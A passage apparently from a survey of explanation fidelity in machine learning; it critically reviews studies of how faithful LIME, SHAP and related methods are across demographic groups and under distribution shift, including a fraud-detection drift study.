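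Balagopalan and colleagues report that many of the smaller gaps are statistically significant, but the test may be easy to pass. They used a one-sided test, which gives a significant result if all five values are positive. If they applied it to the absolute gaps, which can't be negative, noise alone would be enough for significance. The evidence for the two gaps above 20 points doesn't depend on this test, since those gaps are about five and ten times their standard deviations across repetitions.

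### The worse-served group is not always the minority

On Adult, LIME's explanations were less accurate for the larger group, although the smaller group, with less data, might be expected to get the worse ones. Balagopalan and colleagues don't name the worse-served group, but it can be worked out from the two gaps they report. As shown earlier, dividing that group's gap from the average by the gap between the two groups gives the better-served group's share of the data. That share is 6.9/20.6, or about a third, so the worse-served sex makes up about two thirds. Explanations were 6.9 points less accurate than average for the majority and 13.7 points more accurate than average for the minority.

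For the global surrogates, Balagopalan and colleagues list the group with the least accurate explanations. Group size alone would have been a poor guide to which group this was. Across the three datasets with two groups, it was the larger group in six of the twelve combinations and the smaller group in the other six. It was the smaller group all four times on the intensive-care data, and the larger group three times out of four on each of the other two datasets.

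### What a 20-point gap means

The gap on Adult depends heavily on the cut-off. LIME's gap between the sexes was 3.0 points instead of 20.6 when measured by AUROC, which depends only on how the surrogate ranks people. For the logistic regression on the law-school data, LIME's ranking was essentially perfect in every group, but accuracy gaps of 1.5 to 2 points remained.

For example, suppose a surrogate's probability is always 0.1 lower than the model's. The surrogate ranks people in the same order as the model, but it predicts a different class from the model for anyone whose model probability is between 0.5 and 0.6. If 2% of one group and 22% of the other fall in that range, fidelity is 98% for the first group and 78% for the second.

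A researcher studying the model as a whole may need only the ranking, but it is little help to an applicant whom the model narrowly approved and whose explanation comes from a surrogate that would have rejected them.

### Why SHAP had no gap at all

SHAP had perfect fidelity for every group because the test guaranteed it. Balagopalan and colleagues calculated SHAP's prediction as the average output over the background data plus the attributions, and that sum always equals the model's output. In the building example, the average is 472 kWh, and SHAP's explanation of the heating day gives 472 + 20 + 2 − 114 = 380 kWh, which is the model's prediction. Yet the same explanation did worse than a coin toss at picking the feature that moved the prediction.

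The guarantee no longer holds when an explanation leaves features out, as explanations meant for people often do. If we keep only the two largest attributions, the heating day comes to 378 kWh instead of 380, and the cooling day with the same people and sunshine comes to 454 instead of 460. The error is three times as large on the cooling day. When Balagopalan and colleagues restricted the explanations to fewer features, gaps between groups appeared for SHAP and grew for LIME.

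### A second study, with different tests

Dai and colleagues measured fidelity by checking whether the features an explanation ranks highest are the ones the model relies on. On this measure, SHAP explanations were more faithful for some groups than for others.

They compared men with women in datasets on German credit applicants and school students, and compared racial groups in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression and a three-layer neural network. They tested LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, vanilla gradients, SmoothGrad and MAPLE. Vanilla gradients use the slope of the model's output at the input, SmoothGrad averages that slope over noisy copies of the input, and MAPLE fits linear models that approximate the original model near each input.

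They looked at four qualities: fidelity, stability under small input changes, stability across repeated runs, and sparsity, measured as the number of features with an attribution above 0.01. They measured fidelity with the noise test described earlier, which disturbs every feature outside the explanation's top five. For logistic regression only, they could also measure fidelity as the overlap between the explanation's top five features and the five with the largest coefficients.

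After repeating each experiment on five random splits of the data, they tested whether the two groups' averages differed.

| Quality | Significant differences | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, noise test | 11 | 36 |
| Fidelity, overlap with coefficients | 2 | 18 |
| Sparsity | 11 | 36 |
| Stability under input changes | 5 | 36 |
| Stability across repeated runs | 1 | 36 |

Of the 162 comparisons, 30 (18.5%) were statistically significant. If there were no real differences, a 5% threshold would produce about eight significant results by chance. The other 132 comparisons are not good evidence of equal explanation quality, because with five values per group, this test reaches significance only when the two sets barely overlap.

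Integrated Gradients had significant differences in 9 of its 27 comparisons, SHAP in 8, vanilla gradients in 6, LIME and SmoothGrad in 3 each, and MAPLE in 1. SHAP therefore had more significant differences than LIME, whereas in Balagopalan and colleagues' study LIME had the largest gaps and SHAP had none. A finding that a method is fair or unfair to a group holds only for the definition of fidelity used to measure it.

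Dai and colleagues conclude that disparities are more likely when the model is complex. Their counts support this only weakly, since 15 of the 30 significant differences came from logistic regressions, the simpler models. Without the overlap test, which can't be used on neural networks, 13 of 72 comparisons were significant for logistic regression and 15 of 72 for neural networks. The noise test alone gives stronger support, with 4 significant differences for logistic regression and 7 for neural networks, and the groups' averages were generally further apart for the neural networks.

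Some of these differences may not be faults in the explanations. Dai and colleagues point out that a model may use more features for one group, in which case a longer explanation is correct. They say that a gap in fidelity, by contrast, always indicates a problem with the explanation method, but their own results on the German credit dataset suggest otherwise. For a logistic regression, vanilla gradients rank the features in the same order for everyone, so men and women get the same top five. As expected, men and women did not differ on the overlap test (p = 1.0), but they differed significantly on the noise test (p = 0.032).

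The ranking was identical, so it can't be the cause. A more likely cause is that noise changes a logistic regression's output more when the predicted probability is near 0.5 than when it is near 0 or 1. A group with more borderline cases would then score worse, however good its explanations were.

### Sentences that differ only in gender

One way around this problem is to compare cases that are identical except for the group. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) did this with text in *Gender Bias in Explainability*. They found only three earlier studies of disparities in explanations of this kind, all on tabular data and including the two from 2022, so there seems to have been little follow-up work.

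The researchers had language models classify each sentence in pairs such as "She takes her to a hospital" and "He takes her to a hospital". They then scored explanations from six attribution methods on faithfulness, robustness and complexity. The five models were GPT-2 and four based on BERT, an older model widely used for classifying text. One dataset had 1,610 pairs, and another had 1,675 pairs that expressed stereotypes. A third consisted of the COMPAS records converted to text, without pairs.

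All six explanation methods showed significant gender differences in at least some settings. The differences persisted when the models learned only from balanced data, so Dhaini and colleagues attribute them mainly to the methods.

The pairing makes this comparison better controlled than the earlier ones. In the first dataset, however, the model's task is to identify the gender in the sentence, so "she" and "he" sentences belong to different classes, and a difference between genders could equally be a difference between classes. Also, with more than 1,600 pairs, even a very small difference can be statistically significant.

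The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a 2020 study as finding that SHAP and LIME explanations of healthcare predictions were less faithful and less stable for minority patients. That finding would predate both 2022 studies, but the 2020 study isn't among the three that Dhaini and colleagues found, so it's worth checking the original before relying on the claim.

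### When auditors use a surrogate to judge fairness

Fidelity gaps matter for audits because an auditor may study a surrogate to find out whether the model it approximates is fair. A common measure of fairness is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' average predictions. Balagopalan and colleagues proved a result about when the surrogate's gap matches the model's.

Let B(x) be the model's prediction for a person, E(x) the surrogate's, and ε(x) = E(x) − B(x) the surrogate's signed error. Within each group, the average of E is the average of B plus the average of ε. Subtracting one group from the other gives

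parity gap of E − parity gap of B = mean ε in group 1 − mean ε in group 0

Suppose a model approves 60% of each of two equally large groups. A surrogate matches the model's decisions for everyone in group 0, but in group 1 it rejects some people the model approves, who make up a tenth of that group. The surrogate agrees with the model on 95% of people overall, but it approves 60% of group 0 and only 50% of group 1. An auditor relying on the surrogate would report a ten-point bias that the model doesn't have. Errors in the other direction could hide a bias that the model does have.

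Now suppose the surrogate also approves a different tenth of group 1, whom the model rejects. Its approval rate for that group returns to 60% and the audit gives the right result, even though the surrogate is now wrong about a fifth of the group. LIME showed a similar pattern on the Adult network, where its accuracy differed by 20.6 points between the sexes but its mean signed error differed by only 0.8. An auditor using LIME's probabilities would have found nearly the right difference between the sexes, even though LIME misclassified far more people of one sex than of the other.

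### Would a gap change anyone's decision?

Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law-school admissions officer who sees a prediction of whether an applicant will pass the bar, together with an explanation. They assumed the following chances that the officer decides correctly:

| | Good explanation | Poor explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | 92.8% | 90% |
| Model is wrong | 65.0% | 68% |

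The figures for good explanations come from a study by Bansal and colleagues in which people judged beer reviews with the help of LIME. The figures for poor explanations are Balagopalan and colleagues' own reasonable guesses. They set average fidelity at 85%, then raised it for one sex and lowered it for the other by up to 15 points. As this fidelity gap grew, the officer's accuracy differed more between men and women. They estimate that the gap would cause wrong decisions for more than 200 of the roughly 60,000 people who apply to American law schools in a typical year.

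The effect is small, and its direction follows from the assumptions. For a model that is right 95% of the time, a good explanation raises the officer's accuracy by 0.95 × 2.8 − 0.05 × 3.0, or about 2.5 percentage points. In the most extreme case, all members of one sex and 70% of the other get good explanations, and the officer's accuracy differs between them by about 0.75 percentage points. Under these assumptions, good explanations help whenever the model is right more than about 52% of the time, so the group that gets fewer of them will do worse. Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are strong and call for studies with real users. In the fraud experiment described earlier, real analysts showed no clear benefit from explanations.

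### Attempts to close the gaps

Balagopalan and colleagues tried retraining the surrogates. For LIME they used Just Train Twice, which fits the surrogate once, gives more weight to the examples it got wrong and fits it again. The method needs no group labels, which is useful because LIME's altered copies are synthetic and have no recorded sex or race. It reduced the AUROC gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets but not on the reoffending data. Gaps of one to two points remained in some cases, including on Adult, the dataset for which they report a significant improvement at the lenient 10% level.

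For the decision tree, they repeated examples from smaller groups until all groups were the same size. This made little difference on most datasets, but it substantially widened the gap for the logistic regression on the intensive-care data. Neither kind of retraining had much effect on overall fidelity.

They also changed the model being explained, by training the neural network against an adversary trained to infer a person's group from the network's predictions. On the law-school data, the decision tree's mean accuracy gap was then 0.8 points, compared with 3.9 when the tree imitated an ordinary network that was also trained on the raw, unbalanced data. But the fairer network was a poor predictor, with an AUROC of 62%, where 50% is no better than guessing. When they pushed it further towards equal treatment, it predicted a pass for over 99% of students. A surrogate can easily imitate such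 a model equally well for every group, because the model's predictions hardly vary.

*Fairness and Explainability* (Zhao, Wang and Derr, 2023) tries to make explanations equally good across groups by adding a training penalty when the network represents two groups differently, either with all features present or with the most important one masked. It then takes the explanations with the highest fidelity scores and compares what share of each group they include and how good they are on average for each group.

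Their method had the best combined score for predictive performance, fair predictions and equal explanations on all four datasets, but explanation quality contributed little to that score. The method never had the smallest gap between groups on either explanation measure in any dataset. On German credit, both gaps were larger than an ordinary network's (10.0 against 4.5 points, and 12.9 against 8.9). Both measures use only the best explanations, so they would not show whether one group's worst explanations were useless.

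Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, propose a more recent remedy for hate-speech detection. They used 20,148 social media posts in which people had marked the words that justified their judgement. They computed how well attributions matched the marked words for posts about each of eight groups, such as women, refugees and Jewish people, and defined the gap as the largest difference between any two groups. They then trained a classifier to predict the marked words and to make it harder for an adversary to guess which group a post was about. They report that the gap shrank substantially with both Integrated Gradients and SHAP, although stronger pressure from the adversary somewhat reduced classification performance.

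They measured plausibility, meaning agreement with human judgement, not fidelity, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the classifier's reasons. If a classifier flags a post because it mentions refugees, an explanation that highlights a nearby insult instead will match the human markings well but misrepresent why the classifier flagged the post. Equal agreement across all eight groups would therefore not show whether such misleading explanations are more common for some groups.

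## How does a shift in the data change the quality of an explanation?

The 2022 studies used their datasets unchanged, so they could show that LIME explained one sex less accurately than the other, but not why. One possible cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

The fidelity score of a single explanation depends on the input, the model, and the explainer's settings, including any background data, but not on the true outcome. If a shift leaves the input, model, and settings unchanged for a given case, the score also stays the same, apart from variation due to random sampling. The shift can then only change how often such cases occur.

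| Kind of shift | What differs | What can move the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs | The mix of cases, and the model's behaviour where it has little data |
| Label shift | How common each outcome is | The mix of cases |
| Concept shift | How the outcome depends on the inputs | Nothing, until someone trains a model on the new data |
| Omitted variable | A cause of the outcome that the model never receives | The shape of the model that training produces |
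| Input corruption | Noise, blur or similar damage to the input | The model's behaviour on damaged inputs |
| Model replacement | The model | The match between an old explanation and the new model |

Under any of these shifts, whoever runs the explainer may also update its background data, and that changes the attributions too.

### Splitting a change in the average

An aggregate score can fall because the shares of the slices changed or because their conditional scores did. Let p and m be a slice's share and score before the shift, and p′ and m′ the same quantities afterwards. Then

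change in aggregate = Σ (p′ − p)(m + m′)/2 + Σ (m′ − m)(p + p′)/2

where Σ means adding over all slices. The first sum is the part due to changed shares and the second is the part due to changed scores.

Method A from earlier scored 0.90 in a common condition and 0.30 in a rare one. If a shift raises the rare condition's share from 5% to 20% and the two scores fall to 0.88 and 0.20, the aggregate drops from 0.87 to 0.744, a loss of 0.126. Using the averages of the before and after values, the changed shares account for 0.15 × (0.89 − 0.25) = 0.096 of the loss, and the changed scores account for 0.875 × 0.02 + 0.125 × 0.10 = 0.030. About three quarters of the apparent decline therefore comes from the change in the mix, and repairing the explainer's new faults would recover only about a quarter.

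Whether a fall in the average score counts as a change in the slices' shares of the data or a change within a slice depends on how the slices are defined. If heating days become colder on average, the score for heating days may fall because very cold days, which always had poor explanations, are now more common. If cold and very cold days were separate slices, the same fall would count as a change in shares.

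Under label shift, outcomes become more or less common, but the inputs that go with each outcome stay the same. Fraud might become more common, for example, while fraudulent purchases look the same as before. If each slice is one outcome, and the model and explainer are unchanged, the shift changes each slice's share of the data but not its explanation score. The fraud researchers undid a label shift when they restored the true fraud rate. If the slices are defined another way, their scores can change too. If fraud is concentrated among large purchases, more fraud changes the mix of cases within that slice and so changes its score.

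A change in the mix of conditions has less effect on the average score when the scores for those conditions are close, as they sometimes are. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) scores eight attribution methods on a model that answers questions about images, separately for right and wrong answers. On the MMStar benchmark, all eight had worse deletion scores when the answer was wrong, but only by 0.017 to 0.040. If the share of wrong answers rose from 20% to 50%, each method's average deletion score would worsen by at most 0.012. On the insertion test, three methods did better on wrong answers.

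### Inputs the model has rarely seen

Covariate shift changes the distribution of the inputs while their relation to the outcome stays the same. It may only change how often each condition occurs, as when a building has an unusually cold year. It may also introduce inputs for which the model had little training data. Training does little to constrain the model's output for those inputs, and the output may curve in ways that a simple explanation can't approximate.

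*Faithful to What?* (2025) tested this with a neural network trained on Californian house prices from only the middle 80% of the income range. A linear surrogate's fidelity stayed high in the richest tenth but fell to 0.289 in the poorest tenth, where the network's behaviour was highly nonlinear. Both tenths lay outside the training data, so being outside it doesn't by itself make an explanation unfaithful. In the richest tenth, the relationship between the network's predictions and actual prices also changed, which fidelity can't detect.

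How much fidelity an explanation loses also depends on the kind of covariate shift. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) trained five-layer networks on synthetic data with up to ten features, then changed the features' correlations, means or variances. When the correlations changed, MUSE lost the most fidelity, closely followed by LIME and SHAP. When the means changed, LIME and SHAP lost much less than MUSE. ROPE, the paper's own method, was the most robust in both cases, and its fidelity fell by less than 10% when the correlations changed. The labels in this data were random, so the networks had no real pattern to learn and may have been more irregular than usual.

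Some explainers describe a language model's internal activity as a combination of recurring patterns. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves an upper limit on how much faithfulness such an explainer can lose when the data shifts. The limit is proportional to the change in the activity's second moments, which are the average products of pairs of internal values. In two small language models, text from a different period caused the smallest change and the smallest loss, while text from a different domain and adversarial text caused larger changes and losses. The ordering was the same in both models, but the tests covered only three kinds of shift.

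LIME can face covariate shift even when the data in use matches the training data, because it runs the model on altered copies of an input, and these can differ from the training data. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) compared such copies with similar real posts from online newsgroups. Statistical tests often detected a difference in distribution between the copies and the real posts, and between the classifier's outputs for each. The fidelity of LIME's surrogate models was not much better than random.

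### The same case against a different background

For a linear model, the SHAP formula multiplies a feature's weight by the input minus the background mean. With a weight of 2, an input of 3 and a background mean of 1, the attribution is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. If newer background data has a mean of 4, the attribution becomes 2 × (3 − 4) = −2, even though the model, the input and the prediction are the same.

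Both numbers are correct. The first explains why the output is higher than it was for typical cases in the old data, and the second explains why it is lower than for typical cases now. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the background to suit the question. For example, a rejected loan applicant may care more about how they differ from accepted applicants than from everyone in the training set.

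*Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that SHAP values for a set of reference cases are the average of the values computed against each case alone, so a background that mixes old and new data averages their attributions too. With equal amounts of old and new data, the attribution above is 1, the average of 4 and −2, which doesn't describe the comparison with either the old or the new data well.

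The ranking of features can change too, as it did in the building. In an example from the *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), an output of 10 is split into attributions of 1, 2, 3 and 4 with a background of zeros. When the background is instead 100 random points between 0 and 10, the base value is 20.36 and the attributions are −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93, which reverses the features' ranking by absolute size.

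Attributions can stop being comparable even when the feature means match. *Explanation Shift* (2022) considers a version of SHAP that uses correlations between features to fill in unknown values. Suppose a model adds two standardised features, whose values for one case are 1 and −1. If the features are uncorrelated in the background data, the attributions are 1 and −1. If their correlation rises to 0.5, the attributions become 1.5 and −1.5, even though each feature's mean and spread have not changed.

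Some changes after an update are sampling noise. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) drew background sets repeatedly and found that SHAP's feature rankings fluctuated more when the sets were small. The most and least important features changed rank less than those in the middle. Drawing several background sets from the same period would show how much the rankings would vary without a shift.

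Integrated Gradients also depends on its baseline. *TriGuard* (2025) measures how much image attributions change when a blurred copy of the image replaces an all-zero baseline, and treats a large change as a sign of brittle explanations. But the attributions explain how the model's output for the image differs from its output for the baseline, so some of the change is legitimate.

### When the world changes but the model does not

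Suppose the owner of the office building fits better blinds, and the real effect of sunshine falls by half. This is concept shift, because the same weather now leads to different electricity use. The old model still adds or subtracts 10 kWh per hour of sunshine, and LIME's explanation still shows this correctly. The explanation therefore keeps its perfect fidelity to the model but describes the building less accurately. An engineer debugging the model can still use it, but it would mislead an engineer deciding whether to buy more blinds.

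*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) offers a controlled way to study such changes. The method fits a causal model to real data, weakens or strengthens a chosen relation by a set percentage, and generates new test data at each step. A classifier's breaking point is the smallest change that pushes its performance below an agreed minimum. The paper tests classifiers, but a researcher could plot an explanation metric in the same way. For a frozen classifier, fidelity would stay the same if only the outcome's dependence on the inputs changed. It could change if the relations among the inputs changed, because the classifier would receive different inputs.

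Omitting a variable has a similar effect. If the building's model had been trained without the cooling or heating mode, it would have learned an average effect of about +9 kWh per hour of sunshine. LIME would report +9 with perfect fidelity, but that number would be wrong for both modes. If another feature, such as outside temperature, were correlated with the mode, a flexible model could use it to partly reconstruct the mode. The model would then predict better, but its output would change sharply between warm and cold days, which is harder for a linear surrogate to approximate.

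### Changing one cause at a time

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulated these causes separately. They generated data for 20,000 people in two groups, giving each person two features, L and C, and a yes-or-no outcome. The chance of a yes was 0.1 or 0.9, depending on whether a weighted combination of the features fell above or below a threshold. They trained a logistic regression and a four-layer neural network on 70% of the data and used LIME to explain the models' predictions on the rest. They again measured fidelity as agreement between the explanation and the model on the predicted class, and they repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

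The four simulations worked as follows:

- Sample size: the disadvantaged group made up between 50% and 5% of the training data.
- Covariate shift: they removed members of that group with low values of L from the training data, until the training values covered only 20% of the range in the test data.
- Concept shift: they changed how L affected the outcome in that group.
- Omitted variable: they left out C and increased its direct effect on the outcome from 0 to 1.5.

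In the paper's formula, L always has a weight of 0.5 in the advantaged group. In the disadvantaged group, its weight is 0.5 at the "low" concept-shift setting, −0.5 at "moderate" and −1.5 at "high". The low setting therefore contains no concept shift, and the high one reverses L's effect and triples its size.

The table gives the difference in fidelity between the groups for the neural network, in percentage points. The variable left out or included is group membership in the first three rows and C in the last row.

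| Simulation | Mild to severe setting | Variable left out | Variable included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 50% to 5% of training data | 0.2 to 0.2 | 1.1 to at most 1.6 |
| Covariate shift | 100% to 20% overlap | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 4.5 |
| Concept shift | Moderate to high | 3.7 to 27.6 | 1.5 to 5.9 |
| Omitted variable | Effect of 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.3 to 1.6 | 0.1 to 0.1 |

Concept shift produced by far the largest gap, but the simulations don't show that it is the most harmful cause in general. Reversing and tripling an effect is a drastic change, and it can't be measured on the same scale as shrinking a group to 5% of the data.

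More surprisingly, sample size had little effect. When the network did not receive group membership, its gap was the same whether the group supplied half the training data or a twentieth of it. Both groups followed the same rule in that simulation, so the larger group's data was enough for the network to learn the rule for both groups.

Adding group membership to the network's inputs widened the gap under covariate shift but narrowed it under concept shift. Mhasawade and colleagues relate this to whether the group affects the outcome. Under covariate shift, group membership had no effect once L and C were known, so the network could only learn false associations from it. Under concept shift, the group determined how L affected the outcome. A network without group membership as an input could still infer the group from L, which tended to be higher in one group. This would create a sharp bend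 that a linear surrogate fits poorly, which is probably why the gap reached 27.6 points.

As in the 2022 study, the logistic regressions had much smaller gaps, below 0.6 points under concept shift and at most 2.2 points under covariate shift. But under strong concept shift, a logistic regression that isn't given group membership has to use the same weight for L in both groups, although the true weights have opposite signs. Its explanations can be equally faithful for both groups while its predictions are poor for one of them, and the difference in predictive accuracy between the groups grew as the shift increased.

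### What happened on real data

Mhasawade and colleagues repeated the exercise on Adult, the income dataset in which the 2022 researchers had found a gap of 20.6 points between men and women. They treated men as the disadvantaged group because the models predicted men's incomes less accurately. In the test for concept shift, the neural network's gap was 7.8 points with gender as an input and 6.7 without it. The logistic regression's gaps were 6.3 and 4.6. Men make up about two thirds of the dataset, and the gap from the average was about a third of each figure, which again suggests that the explanations were less accurate for men.

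In the simulation, leaving out group membership increased the neural network's gap under concept shift, but on Adult it reduced the gap. Leaving out nationality, the omitted variable, also reduced the network's gap, from 8.3 to 7.0 points. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the findings for both causes as consistent.

The other two checks also differed from the simulations. Raising men's share of the training data from 5% to 50% cut the gap from 3.8 to 1.4 points for one logistic regression and from 2.1 to 1.1 for the other. To test covariate shift, the researchers removed men who worked long hours from the training data. As they restored the overlap, one neural network's gap fell from 4.6 to 2.9 points, but the other's rose from 0.5 to 2.9.

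The simulations show that properties of the data can create a fidelity gap even when the explainer stays the same, but they don't provide a rule for predicting the gap in a new dataset. The researchers tested only LIME, and on Adult they could not vary the strength of the concept shift or the effect of nationality. The sexes in that dataset also differed in many other ways.

### Corrupted images

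Corruption changes an image without changing the object photographed. It takes many forms, and a single average over them can mislead. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) shows this for a related task, detecting a classifier's errors. It tests whether a prediction that stays the same under small changes to an image is more likely to be right. Across all corruptions of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, adding this consistency information to the classifier's confidence left the detector's AUROC unchanged at 0.814. On noisy images alone, it raised AUROC by 0.13 when the detector was trained on labelled examples of the same corruption, but by 0.002 when it was trained only on other families of corruption, such as blur.

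*AR2* (2025) trains image classifiers so that the heat maps for clean and corrupted versions of an image match. Matching heat maps are a sensible goal for a classifier, which should recognise a dog by the same features in fog as in sunshine, but they would be a poor test of an explanation. If fog makes a classifier rely on the background, a faithful heat map has to highlight it.

In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) added small amounts of noise to CIFAR-10 images and used Integrated Gradients to explain a classifier's outputs. The attributions barely changed, with a stability score of 0.992 out of 1. But when the researchers removed pixels in the order the attributions ranked them, the classifier's output did not fall steadily. They suspect that the method emphasised edges and textures over more meaningful features. None of these three works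 reports explanation fidelity separately for each kind of corruption.

### A new model with an old explanation

After the new blinds are installed, the building's owner retrains the model. On heating days, the effect of sunshine changes from −10 to −5 kWh per hour of sun, so Integrated Gradients now gives −20 instead of −40 for the earlier day with 4 hours of sun. The old report accurately explains a model that is no longer running, and its published fidelity score was also measured on that model.

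Comparing old and new explanations by eye may not reveal the problem. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) generated explanations for 190 small pictures of clothing, first with a model trained on such pictures and then with models trained on handwritten digits, birds and dogs, or general photographs. With Integrated Gradients, the heat maps from the other models had a visual similarity of 0.67 to 0.70 to those from the clothing model, where 1 means identical, but the correlation between their pixel rankings was practically zero. A few methods, such as guided backpropagation, produced somewhat correlated rankings in some comparisons, but most did not.

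Other methods produced explanations that changed too little when the model changed. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of an image classifier with random ones, layer by layer from the top. Guided backpropagation and several related methods produced nearly the same heat maps even after the upper layers were randomized. These methods would score very well for stability when the model is replaced, because their output hardly depends on those layers.

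The researchers also showed explanations to 54 people acting as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants rejected the model with a randomised top layer because its predicted labels were wrong, and rarely because of the explanations. If a replacement model predicted well for different reasons, its labels would not reveal the change.

### Does a reliable explanation stay the same?

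Sengupta and colleagues propose a family of stability scores called the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI). The member for distribution shift, ERI-D, compares the average explanation before and after:

ERI-D = 1 / (1 + d(average explanation before, average explanation after))

Here d is a distance between two lists of attributions. A score of 1 means the average explanation did not change. The definition is meant for small shifts, such as seasonal variation and mild sensor bias. The paper's main results cover noise, duplicated features, time and retraining, but not ERI-D.

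The premise is that explanations should not change much under such shifts. The office building is a counterexample because LIME's coefficients are right in both modes. If the share of heating days rises from 5% to 50%, the average coefficient for sunshine falls from +9 to 0, while the one for people stays at +2. With ordinary distance, ERI-D is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10, close to the worst possible score, although every explanation is correct.

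The engineer's surrogate gets the opposite result. It uses the cooling formula every day, so its coefficients never change and its ERI-D is 1. But its mean error rises from 8 to 80 kWh, because the formula is wrong on half the days instead of one in twenty.

Sengupta and colleagues prove a guarantee for ERI-D that if explanations differ by at most L times the distance between their inputs, the average explanation moves by at most L times the distance between the two datasets. With the mode coded as 0 or 1, L is 20 in the building and the datasets are 0.45 apart, so the guarantee allows the average explanation to move by up to 9, which is how far it moved.

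The score also depends on choices unrelated to the explanations' accuracy. With output in megawatt-hours, the same movement is 0.009 and ERI-D is 0.99. A cosine distance, which ignores the output's units, gives 0.56. The background data also matters. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes a model that adds two features, one between 0 and 1 and one between 1 and 2. If the features swap ranges, the distribution of predictions stays the same but the attributions shift. With the old background data, the average SHAP values move from 0 for both features to +1 and −1, and ERI-D is 0.41. With updated background data, both averages are 0 again and ERI-D is 1.

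Sengupta and colleagues expect explanations to change abruptly when a system moves from one regime to another. They also say that reliability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. Their own results cast doubt on whether it is necessary. In one comparison, a gradient-based explanation scored only 0.21 for stability over time, yet its top-ranked features gave a predictive score (R²) of 0.87. A constant explanation scored 1 for stability and about 0 for prediction.

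A low ERI-D can still justify investigating, and methods for detecting shifted attributions build on the same idea. To find out whether the explanations have failed, an evaluator has to measure fidelity before and after the shift in each slice of the data.

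## What has been measured over time and across operating conditions?

Researchers have rarely scored explanations both before and after a real change in the data. Ozechi (2026) did so for a fraud detector in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, measuring fidelity in each of four later periods.

### A fraud detector in four later periods

Ozechi used a public dataset of transactions with 376 usable features. He put the transactions in time order, trained the detector on the earliest 60%, and divided the rest into four windows of 59,054 transactions each. Depending on the window, between 54% and 70% of the features had a significantly different distribution from the training period, although even small differences are statistically significant in samples this large.

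The detector is an Isolation Forest, which scores how unusual a case is without using the fraud labels. It consists of many trees that split the data at random, and a transaction gets a high anomaly score if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest. ExIFFI, an attribution method made for such forests, follows the transaction down each tree and gives credit to the feature used at each split. The credit is the number of training cases before the split divided by the number that remain on the transaction's side. For example, a split that leaves 2 of 100 cases gets a credit of 50, while one that leaves 50 gets a credit of 2.

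For the deletion score, Ozechi replaced the five highest-ranked features with their training-period medians and measured the change in the anomaly score as a fraction of the original. ExIFFI did far better than a random control. Replacing its top-ranked feature changed the anomaly score 23.8 times as much as replacing a random feature, and replacing twenty features still gave a ratio of 12.2.

Ozechi also trained a separate forest on each window and tested all five forests on all four windows:

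| Forest trained on | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Change, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training period | 0.0349 | 0.0337 | 0.0327 | 0.0317 | −9.1% |
| Window 1 | 0.0328 | 0.0308 | 0.0306 | 0.0293 | −10.7% |
| Window 2 | 0.0335 | 0.0290 | 0.0308 | 0.0304 | −9.2% |
| Window 3 | 0.0314 | 0.0286 | 0.0295 | 0.0303 | −3.5% |
| Window 4 | 0.0306 | 0.0290 | 0.0290 | 0.0289 | −5.6% |

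The fidelity of the original forest's explanations fell by 9.1%, even though the forest itself never changed. Its feature rankings stayed fairly similar, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between adjacent windows. Ozechi correctly warns that steady rankings don't guarantee fidelity in general, but the rankings and fidelity both changed only mildly here, so this result isn't an example of steady rankings hiding a collapse in fidelity.

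Detection and fidelity declined together in this experiment, as Ozechi notes in the discussion. The original forest's PR-AUC, which summarises how well it finds frauds without raising false alarms, fell by 46% between windows 1 and 4. Its F1 score, another measure of detection, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. These drops were large enough to warn of a problem. The paper concludes that detection metrics do not reveal a loss of fidelity, but the study gives no example of explanations failing while those metrics held steady.

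Drift away from the training data may not be the main cause of the decline, either. The forest trained on window 4 had its least faithful explanations in that window, where they should have been most faithful if drift were the main cause. The forest trained on window 2 also scored lowest in its own window. All five forests scored highest in window 1, whatever their training data. Perhaps replacing features changes anomaly scores more for the transactions in that window. Detection followed the same pattern, with every forest's PR-AUC falling by 45% to 49%. Drift may still account for part of the loss of fidelity, since the original forest lost more than the one trained on window 4, but Ozechi gives no confidence intervals for the fidelity scores.

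The average for a window also can't show which transactions' explanations got worse. Fewer than one in twenty transactions were fraudulent in any window. If explanations of frauds started with average fidelity and then fell to zero, the overall average would fall by only about 4%, less than half the drop that Ozechi found.

### Old explanations after an update

A bank that retrains its detector may still have explanations on file from the old one. To test how well the old explanations apply to the new one, Ozechi trained a new forest for each window on all the data up to that point. He then replaced the five features that the original forest's explanation ranked highest and measured the change in the new forest's score.

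The old explanations had 72% to 77% of the effect of fresh ones, and about 14 to 16 times the effect of random features. They had 75% of the effect of fresh ones in the first window and 72% in the last, with no steady decline. Ozechi interprets this as a fixed loss from using an old explanation, rather than one that grows with time, and recommends generating new explanations after every update.

However, Isolation Forests choose their splits at random, so even two forests trained on the same data would disagree to some extent. The comparison doesn't include a second forest trained on the original data, so it is unclear how much of the missing quarter comes from the newer transactions and how much from retraining alone.

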